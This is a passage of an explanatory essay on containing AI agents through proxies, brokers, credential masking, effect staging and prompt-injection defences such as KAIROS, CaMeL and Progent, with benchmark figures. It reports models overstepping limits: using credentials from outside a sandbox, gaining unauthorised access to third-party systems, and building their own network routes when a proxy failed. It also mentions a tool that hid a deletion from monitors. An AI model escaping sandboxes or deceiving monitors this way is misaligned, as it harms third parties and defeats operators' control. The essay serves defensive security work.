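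Agents have quickly become more capable. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier range, which simulates a small, weakly defended company. In the institute's tests, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

A second evaluator also found a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for Sol, but neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

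### How often models try

Anthropic measured inclination in November 2026 by testing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
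| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 is a later model than Mythos 5, so inclination can fall from one version to the next even as ability improves. However, suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. OpenAI's models showed a rise rather than a fall in a different test. In September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

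If $a = 0.001$ and $t$ is taken from Anthropic's percentages, the chance of finding a gap over 10,000 runs is about 98 percent for Mythos 5 and 27 percent for Mythos 5.2. A real sandbox would give different values of $t$. The lower inclination helps a lot in this example, but a thirteenfold rise in ability would cancel the improvement.

An agent can look for a way around a boundary without having a goal of its own. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that boundary-crossing actions occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions and were aimed at completing the user's task. That rate could still mean nearly 100 cases per million completions.

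Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during evaluations. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, so they didn't have to find a gap in the isolation. Anthropic identified two recurring problems: the models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the internet was real, and they were willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

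A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million isn't an estimate of $p$, because the scan deliberately included many kinds of transcript, and a run with no open route couldn't have produced such an incident. Anthropic had first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It missed another set with access, which contained the fourth incident, so the inventory problem affects investigations as well as proxies.

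*OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that an internal research model tried to reach the internet by another route after its sandbox's proxy failed. An operator can't assume that an agent will stop when its approved route fails.

### What the operators changed

OpenAI had already begun to tighten its research environments. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) attributes this to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that OpenAI's upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal.

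After the incident, OpenAI paused frontier-model runs in research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume. It now requires stronger sandboxes for workloads that run model-generated code and for software that a model's output could compromise. It also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges.

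OpenAI designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service doesn't alone give access to the internet or other internal networks. The earlier calculation shows why this helps. If an agent has to find separate gaps in two layers during the same run, and has a 0.001 chance of finding each, its chance of getting through is one in a million per run. Over 10,000 runs, that chance rises to about 1 percent, compared with over 99.99 percent for one layer. The benefit is smaller if both layers depend on the same faulty component. It is also smaller if runs can pass on what they find, because the agent can then look for the gaps one at a time.

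OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which examines a model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the models being monitored. This monitoring can limit how long an agent keeps searching, but an effect that takes seconds will usually be over before anyone responds.

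In October, OpenAI removed live internet access from frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments with several layers of isolation. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) explains that models in training now use a stored version of the web. A proxy for the live web has to check every outgoing request, whereas a stored copy can answer without sending anything to an outside site. However, a stored copy goes out of date and can't support tasks that need a live service. OpenAI notes that these research settings differ from those of its customers, partly because models in development may not have finished their safety training.

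Anthropic also turned off live internet access, in its case for all internal evaluations. It announced this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic will restore access only after confirming that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these," a condition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Until then, its evaluations don't depend on a monitor recognising every unwanted use of the web.

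Operators also use capable models to find gaps before an agent does. OpenAI had its strongest models test the boundaries of its new training environment. The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using a range of models to look for misconfigurations in a staging version of its own research platform. The institute found and fixed several, including a previously unknown one that let attackers impersonate other users.

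If the operator makes $m$ such searches and fixes whatever they find, a gap survives with probability $(1-p)^m$. The chance that it survives and the agent then finds it is

$$(1-p)^m\,\bigl(1-(1-p)^n\bigr)$$

The table assumes 10,000 searches, an equally capable agent with 10,000 runs, and a gap that exists at the start:

| Chance of finding the gap in one run | Agent finds it, no prior search | Agent finds it after the operator's search |
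|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.0001 | 63.2% | 23.3% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Greater capability can therefore reduce the risk if the operator uses it first. The gaps most likely to cause trouble are those the operator's searches could easily miss but the agent has a fair chance of finding. These figures also assume that the repairs work and don't create new gaps.

The advantage disappears if the operator searches with a weaker model than the agent. Suppose the operator's model finds the gap with probability 0.00001 per search, and the agent, a newer model, finds it with probability 0.001 per run. The operator's search misses the gap about 90 percent of the time, and the agent then almost certainly finds it. The operator therefore needs to repeat the search with each new model before deploying it, even if the proxy hasn't changed.

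## Which designs come closest to full mediation?

Searching for gaps with every new model takes less work if the agent has fewer routes, operations and secrets. The designs below reduce what a proxy has to check or give it more evidence for its decisions. Each helps with some of the five conditions but makes the agent less useful.

### Removing the network route

A sandbox with no connection to the outside trivially meets the condition that every network route passes through the proxy, because it has no routes.

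Few agents can work entirely offline, because their models usually run on another company's servers. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how Agentic Workflows, a service that runs coding agents automatically on a repository, handles this. The agent's container has three controlled ways out: a firewall for the internet, a gateway for tools and a separate proxy for calls to the model. That proxy holds the key for the model provider, so the agent doesn't need it.

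*aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents a gateway for tool calls, ranks three ways to stop an agent from bypassing it. The weakest scans configuration files and reports an error if the agent also has built-in shell, file or web tools that overlap with the gateway's. This scan finds only the routes that those files mention. A stronger method puts the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the gateway, without access to the host's files. The strongest keeps all secrets on the gateway.

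The drawback is that some ordinary software stops working. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, most database drivers can't connect. Anthropic suggests running the affected command outside the sandbox, but the command then has the user's full access, and the agent may be able to edit the script that the command runs. A user can therefore end up reopening every route to restore one connection. It is safer to have a trusted program connect to the database and offer the agent only the queries it needs.

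### A broker in place of a shell

Such a program is a broker. Ostia's broker opened files for programs that couldn't open them directly, and an agent's broker can likewise make payments, send emails or query databases for the agent. The agent chooses from a few typed operations, each with a fixed set of fields and permitted values.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that sends web requests only if they fit a fixed format, and that logs in to other machines on the agent's behalf. The agent gets permission to perform a narrow action and never receives the key. The paper presents a prototype and a plan for testing it against prompt injection and tool misuse.

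A broker helps meet three conditions. Its narrow request format leaves little room for the broker and the receiver to interpret a request differently. The request's fields contain everything the broker needs to apply simple rules about them. Because the broker carries out the operation itself, it always decides before the operation takes effect. However, somebody has to write and maintain every operation, and the agent can do only what someone anticipated.

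### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company's agent reads invoices from a mailbox and pays them from an account that holds 60,000 euros.

In the first design, the agent has a shell and the bank's access token, and a network proxy allows connections only to the bank. The proxy stops the agent from sending the invoices to a stranger's server. But every payment request goes to the bank, so the proxy allows them all. If a prompt injection in one invoice takes over the agent, the company could lose all 60,000 euros, unless the bank sets a lower limit.

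A proxy that decrypts the traffic could refuse large payments, but its designers would have to know every operation in the bank's interface that can move money, including batch payments, standing orders and changes to a saved payee's account number.

In the second design, the agent has neither a shell nor the token. It can only ask a broker to pay a given amount to a given payee. The broker makes the payment if the payee is on an approved list, the amount is at most 200 euros and it has made fewer than five payments that day. If it makes $k$ payments of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ euros, the day's loss $L$ satisfies

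$$L \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i \le 5 \times 200 = 1{,}000$$

The calculation doesn't depend on the agent, so the limit is the same whether the agent makes mistakes, follows injected instructions or is far more capable than any current model.

It does depend on the broker. If two requests arrive together and the broker checks both before recording either, it may count only four earlier payments each time and allow a sixth. The broker should therefore reserve a place in the count before it pays. The limit should also cover any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, the agent could make five payments just before and five just after, spending 2,000 euros within minutes. Even with a 24-hour limit, the loss can reach 30,000 euros if nobody looks at the account for 30 days.

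The broker must also be the only route to the money. The limit fails if the agent can find the token in a file, add names to the approved list, or use another tool that pays from the same account.

Even then, the broker can't judge whether an invoice is genuine, whether the goods arrived or whether the price is right. An approved supplier could send a false invoice for 199 euros. The broker can refuse to pay the same invoice number twice, but a false invoice would probably have a new number. Five false payments would use up the day's allowance and delay the real bills. Even on ordinary days, a person has to handle any invoice over 200 euros, any new supplier and any sixth payment.

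### Credential substitution

Many tools expect a password or token and won't work with a purpose-built broker. Credential substitution gives them a placeholder instead, and the proxy swaps in the real secret on the way out. In Claude Code, where Anthropic calls this masking, a token for GitHub works as follows:

1. The user marks the environment variable that holds the token as masked and lists the hosts that may receive it, here only GitHub's programming interface.
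2. Claude Code creates a placeholder for the session and gives it to sandboxed commands in place of the token.
3. A command builds its request as usual, with the placeholder where the token would be, and sends it through the proxy.
4. The proxy checks that the destination is on the sandbox's list of allowed domains, and decrypts the request.
5. If the destination is also on the token's own list, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and forwards it.

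If the command sends the placeholder to some other permitted site, the site receives a meaningless string.

Masking has three requirements. The user must turn on TLS termination, because the proxy can't replace text it can't read. The destination must be on both lists. The masking rule must come from the user's own settings, an administrator or the command line. Claude Code ignores masking rules in a repository's files, because otherwise a downloaded project could send the user's token to a server named in those files.

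Some mistakes are harmless. If TLS termination is off, for example, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails. Others expose the secret:

- If the user lists no hosts for a token, the proxy sends the real one to every allowed domain that a command presents the placeholder to.
- To mask part of a file, the user supplies a pattern that finds the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the file unmasked, and on Linux commands can then read it. Anthropic recommends blocking the file if the pattern might miss a secret.
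- Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer by default, including any credential file that the user forgot to list.

Like the rest of the sandbox, masking covers only shell commands. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask files, so it blocks access to them instead, and tools that need those files to log in stop working.

Credential substitution makes an overlooked route around the proxy less dangerous. An agent that finds one has no valid login for the bank or the code host. It can still do things that need no login, such as uploading source code to a public site.

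The agent can still use the keys through the proxy that holds them. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for healthcare agents, the proxy therefore also limits the number, destinations and size of requests.

### Checks at the receiving service

The bank, mail provider or database can also check requests itself. Every request that could cause the effect has to reach that service, so the check applies whether or not the request came through the proxy. There is also no risk of misjudging how the receiver will handle a request, because the receiver does the checking. For example, if an agent's only database account is read-only, it can't delete records through that database, whichever route its requests take.

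In the invoice example, the company could ask its bank to cap payments from the account at 1,000 euros a day. The limit would still apply if the token leaked or somebody added a second payment tool.

However, the operator can use only the limits that the service offers, and the service usually has no information about the agent's task. *AI Identity* (2026) gives the example of OAuth 2.1, a standard for granting programs limited access to accounts. The service checks that the agent's token is valid and covers the requested operation, but it doesn't detect when an attacker's text has misled a properly authenticated agent into using its access on the wrong target.

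*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving agents a separate hardware-held key for each service, along with a mandate, a person's signed statement of what the agent may do. The person must also approve some actions individually. A service that checks the mandate has some evidence of what the user wanted, but only as much as the mandate specifies, so a mandate to "pay invoices" also covers false invoices.

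### Holding effects before release

Staging means holding an effect until someone or something has checked it, so the monitor has more evidence when it decides.

In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the agent can read the repository's issues and pull requests, but its changes go into a buffer. After the agent finishes, fixed checks remove any kind of change that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, limit the number of changes (to three pull requests, for example), and take out secrets and unwanted content such as web addresses. The agent can't open an issue, wait for a reply and act on it in the same run, because the issue isn't created until the run is over.

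KAIROS decides during the run, and holds only the effects that its policy can't settle. What it can hold depends on the kind of effect:

| Effect | What KAIROS can do |
|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file in the user's project folder | Apply the change to a private copy and merge it later |
| A web request that changes something, such as submitting a form | Hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply |
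| A web request that fetches content | Not hold it, because the agent needs the real reply; decide before sending |
| The agent's written answer to the user | Not hold it; harm from the text alone is outside the design's scope |

For each effect, the policy asks three questions in order:

1. Does an explicit rule forbid the effect? If so, KAIROS refuses it.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
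3. May the data it carries go to this destination?

If the answers to the second and third questions are both yes, KAIROS releases the effect. Otherwise it defers to a judge, which can be a person or a language model. A request to an address that the user named goes through if it carries only public data, while the same request to an address found in an email goes to the judge. The judge can release only what the policy deferred and can't override an explicit rule.

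Monitoring at the virtual machine's boundary doesn't show how the agent's model turned what it read into what it sent. KAIROS therefore compares values. For example, it trusts an address that matches one from a trusted source, ignoring capitalization and spaces. This fails if the agent deliberately disguises a value, such as by encoding it. Hempel and colleagues don't claim that the monitor decides correctly in that case, but their guarantee that nothing leaves until the monitor releases it still applies.

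After KAIROS holds an effect, it also holds later steps, because they may build on that effect, and decides on them as a group. If the judge refuses, KAIROS discards the held changes and notifies the agent, but the agent's context may still contain the stand-in reply. The prototype can keep only one group open at a time, so a new effect that needs holding forces an early decision on the open group.

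On AgentDojo, KAIROS reduced attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1 percent of tasks with KAIROS and 82.7 percent with no defence. When Hempel and colleagues made KAIROS refuse everything it would have deferred to a judge, attack success stayed about the same but task success fell to 42.7 percent. So the policy provides most of the security, and deferring to the judge restores the lost task success. In runs without attacks, the policy released 83 percent of effects by itself, and the judge wrongly refused only one of the rest.

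The results were weaker in two harder tests:

- **Open-ended tasks.** On AgentDyn, where the agent discovers what it has to do as it goes, KAIROS cut attack success from 37.8 to 1.7 percent. But during attacks it also cut task success from 55.5 to 37.1 percent. Tasks that had to continue past one held effect kept 90 percent of their usefulness, and those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent.
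- **An attacker who adapts.** On AutoDojo, a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds to get past the defence. KAIROS cut attack success from 52.4 to 8.8 percent. The remaining attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the judge took the document's instructions as the user's.

Holding effects adds little delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per web request. The judge increased the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 17.7 percent without attacks and 33.6 percent with them.

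However, Hempel and colleagues never tested the attacks at a real virtual machine boundary. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so an adapter passed each tool call to KAIROS as an event. The policy could then use the tool's name, which argument held the destination and whether the action was reversible. A deployed monitor gets only file operations and web requests, so it might have to defer more often and rely more on its judge. The benchmarks also contain no attacks whose steps each look legitimate, the kind deferral is meant for.

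### CaMeL and Progent

Two designs from 2025 work closer to the agent, where more information about each action is available. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (April 2025) complained of "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and called Google DeepMind's CaMeL the exception.

CaMeL splits the agent's work between two language models. The first reads the user's request but nothing untrusted, and writes a short program that lists the tool calls to make. The second reads untrusted text, for instance to summarise an email, but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. Text in an email can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one.

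Progent lets the agent choose its own steps and checks each tool call against rules about the tool's name and arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list calls for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the messaging service Slack. A language model then proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack, and later narrows the Slack rule to the user's own account.

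If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, Progent applies a new policy $P'$ automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

A solver, a program that works out whether logical formulas can be true, checks exactly whether a rule update widens the agent's permissions. Someone or something must approve any widening, so an injection that fools the model proposing the rules can't by itself give the agent a new permission. On AgentDojo, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

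Shi and colleagues reported that Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB, another benchmark of prompt injections. In both tests, Progent automatically approved every widening of its rules. No attack succeeded on AgentDojo when a person reviewed the rules.

Hempel and colleagues later ran both systems on AgentDojo beside KAIROS, with GPT-4.1 as the agent's model:

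| Defence | Attack success rate | Task success rate without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% |

CaMeL let through about one of the 629 attacks, and KAIROS let through about 17. A company whose agent could do serious damage might accept CaMeL's lower task success in exchange for blocking more attacks.

Both older systems did worse here than in earlier reports. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports that CaMeL solved 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. Hempel and colleagues used a different model from Shi and colleagues, had no person available to approve blocked actions, ran each configuration once and compared the systems with their own. I would rely on the general pattern more than on any single figure.

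CaMeL and Progent fit open-ended tasks poorly. In the AgentDyn test without attacks, an agent using Progent completed 6.7 percent of tasks, compared with 53.3 percent for an undefended agent. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of that test because CaMeL writes its program before the task begins.

CaMeL's protection also weakens when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that text one agent treats as untrusted data can reach another agent as a trusted instruction. Their remedy sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In tests with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time with no defence, 0.2 percent when each agent ran CaMeL separately and 0.0 percent with separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with separate channels, but the drop was smaller for more capable models.

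Both designs give the monitor more of the information it needs to decide, but like other checks on tool calls, they do little to cover every route the agent can take to act. Progent can also run as a proxy without changes to the agent, but it then misses any built-in tools that don't use the proxy.

A call can also satisfy every rule about permissions and sources and still be wrong. Arunkumar and colleagues give the example of a maintenance agent that reports three cycles of remaining life for a healthy machine. Their monitor checks such reports against the physical rule that remaining life can't rise, or fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the machine runs. It doesn't catch false entries in other parts of a work order.

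### Analysing the tools themselves

The dishonest patch checker got past monitors of tool calls because its call revealed nothing about the deletion. Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University address this in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026) by analysing a tool's code before the agent uses it.

One example is a tool that writes a file and also sends usage statistics to an outside server, which its description doesn't mention. An automatic analysis of the code lists both effects, and a program on the user's side refuses the call if the policy forbids either. But the analysis can't determine which file the tool will write to, because the agent supplies the path later. The tool's developer therefore wraps each file or network operation in a small sandbox that checks the actual path or address at run time. A second analysis confirms that the developer has wrapped every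 such operation and that the code can't alter the sandbox's settings.

Adam and colleagues replayed three recorded sessions, each in a harmless and a harmful version:

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

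Three sessions can show that the idea works but are too few to show how often it fails. The policies were also assumed to be correct, and the prototype analyses only tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make the analysis easier. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, where the analysis would probably reject more legitimate calls. For a tool on someone else's server, a full system would also need proof that the server runs the analysed code.

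The analysis finds arrows that an operator's inventory would otherwise omit, such as the one from a tool server to the network. The drawback is that tool developers have to change their code.

### How much freedom does the task need?

The main objection to these designs is that they remove what makes agents useful. People use agents for tasks whose steps they can't list in advance, and a broker with one operation could almost be an ordinary program. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their design patterns for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Measurements also support the objection. Task success halved when KAIROS refused everything it would have deferred. In Joos and Pradel's test with the dishonest patch checker, AgentSpec's fixed rules refused seven harmless tool calls, including edits to source files.

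The reply is that tasks differ in how much freedom they need, and an operator doesn't have to give every agent the same tools:

| Task | What the agent has to choose | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Paying routine invoices | A payee and an amount | A broker with fixed limits |
| Answering support emails | The wording | Read-only access, with replies held for review |
| Fixing a bug | Programs, files and the order of steps | A shell in a disposable virtual machine without secrets, with a patch as the only output |
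| Repairing a live system during an outage | Nearly everything, with immediate effects | None of these designs alone; a person has to supervise |

For the bug fix, the agent can run any program inside the machine because little that happens there matters outside. The operator needs full mediation only for what leaves the machine. GitHub's workflows likewise give the agent broad freedom while it works, then permit only a short list of changes afterwards.

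Operators can also split a single job into two parts. One agent could read invoices on a machine whose only network route is to its model, then pass a payee and an amount to the payment broker. The two parts should exchange only those fixed fields, because free text could carry an injection from the first into the second, as Peters-Gill and colleagues found between agents. This method doesn't work for a patch, which is a program and can't be reduced to a few safe fields. Somebody has to review a patch before running it with access to anything valuable.

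Repairing a live system is hard to divide in this way because the agent needs real data to find the fault and real access to fix it. KAIROS could hold some changes, but the agent often needs to know whether one change worked before it can choose the next. A company can limit the damage with backups and restricted accounts, but to let an agent do this work unsupervised, it has to trust the agent's judgement as well as the proxy.
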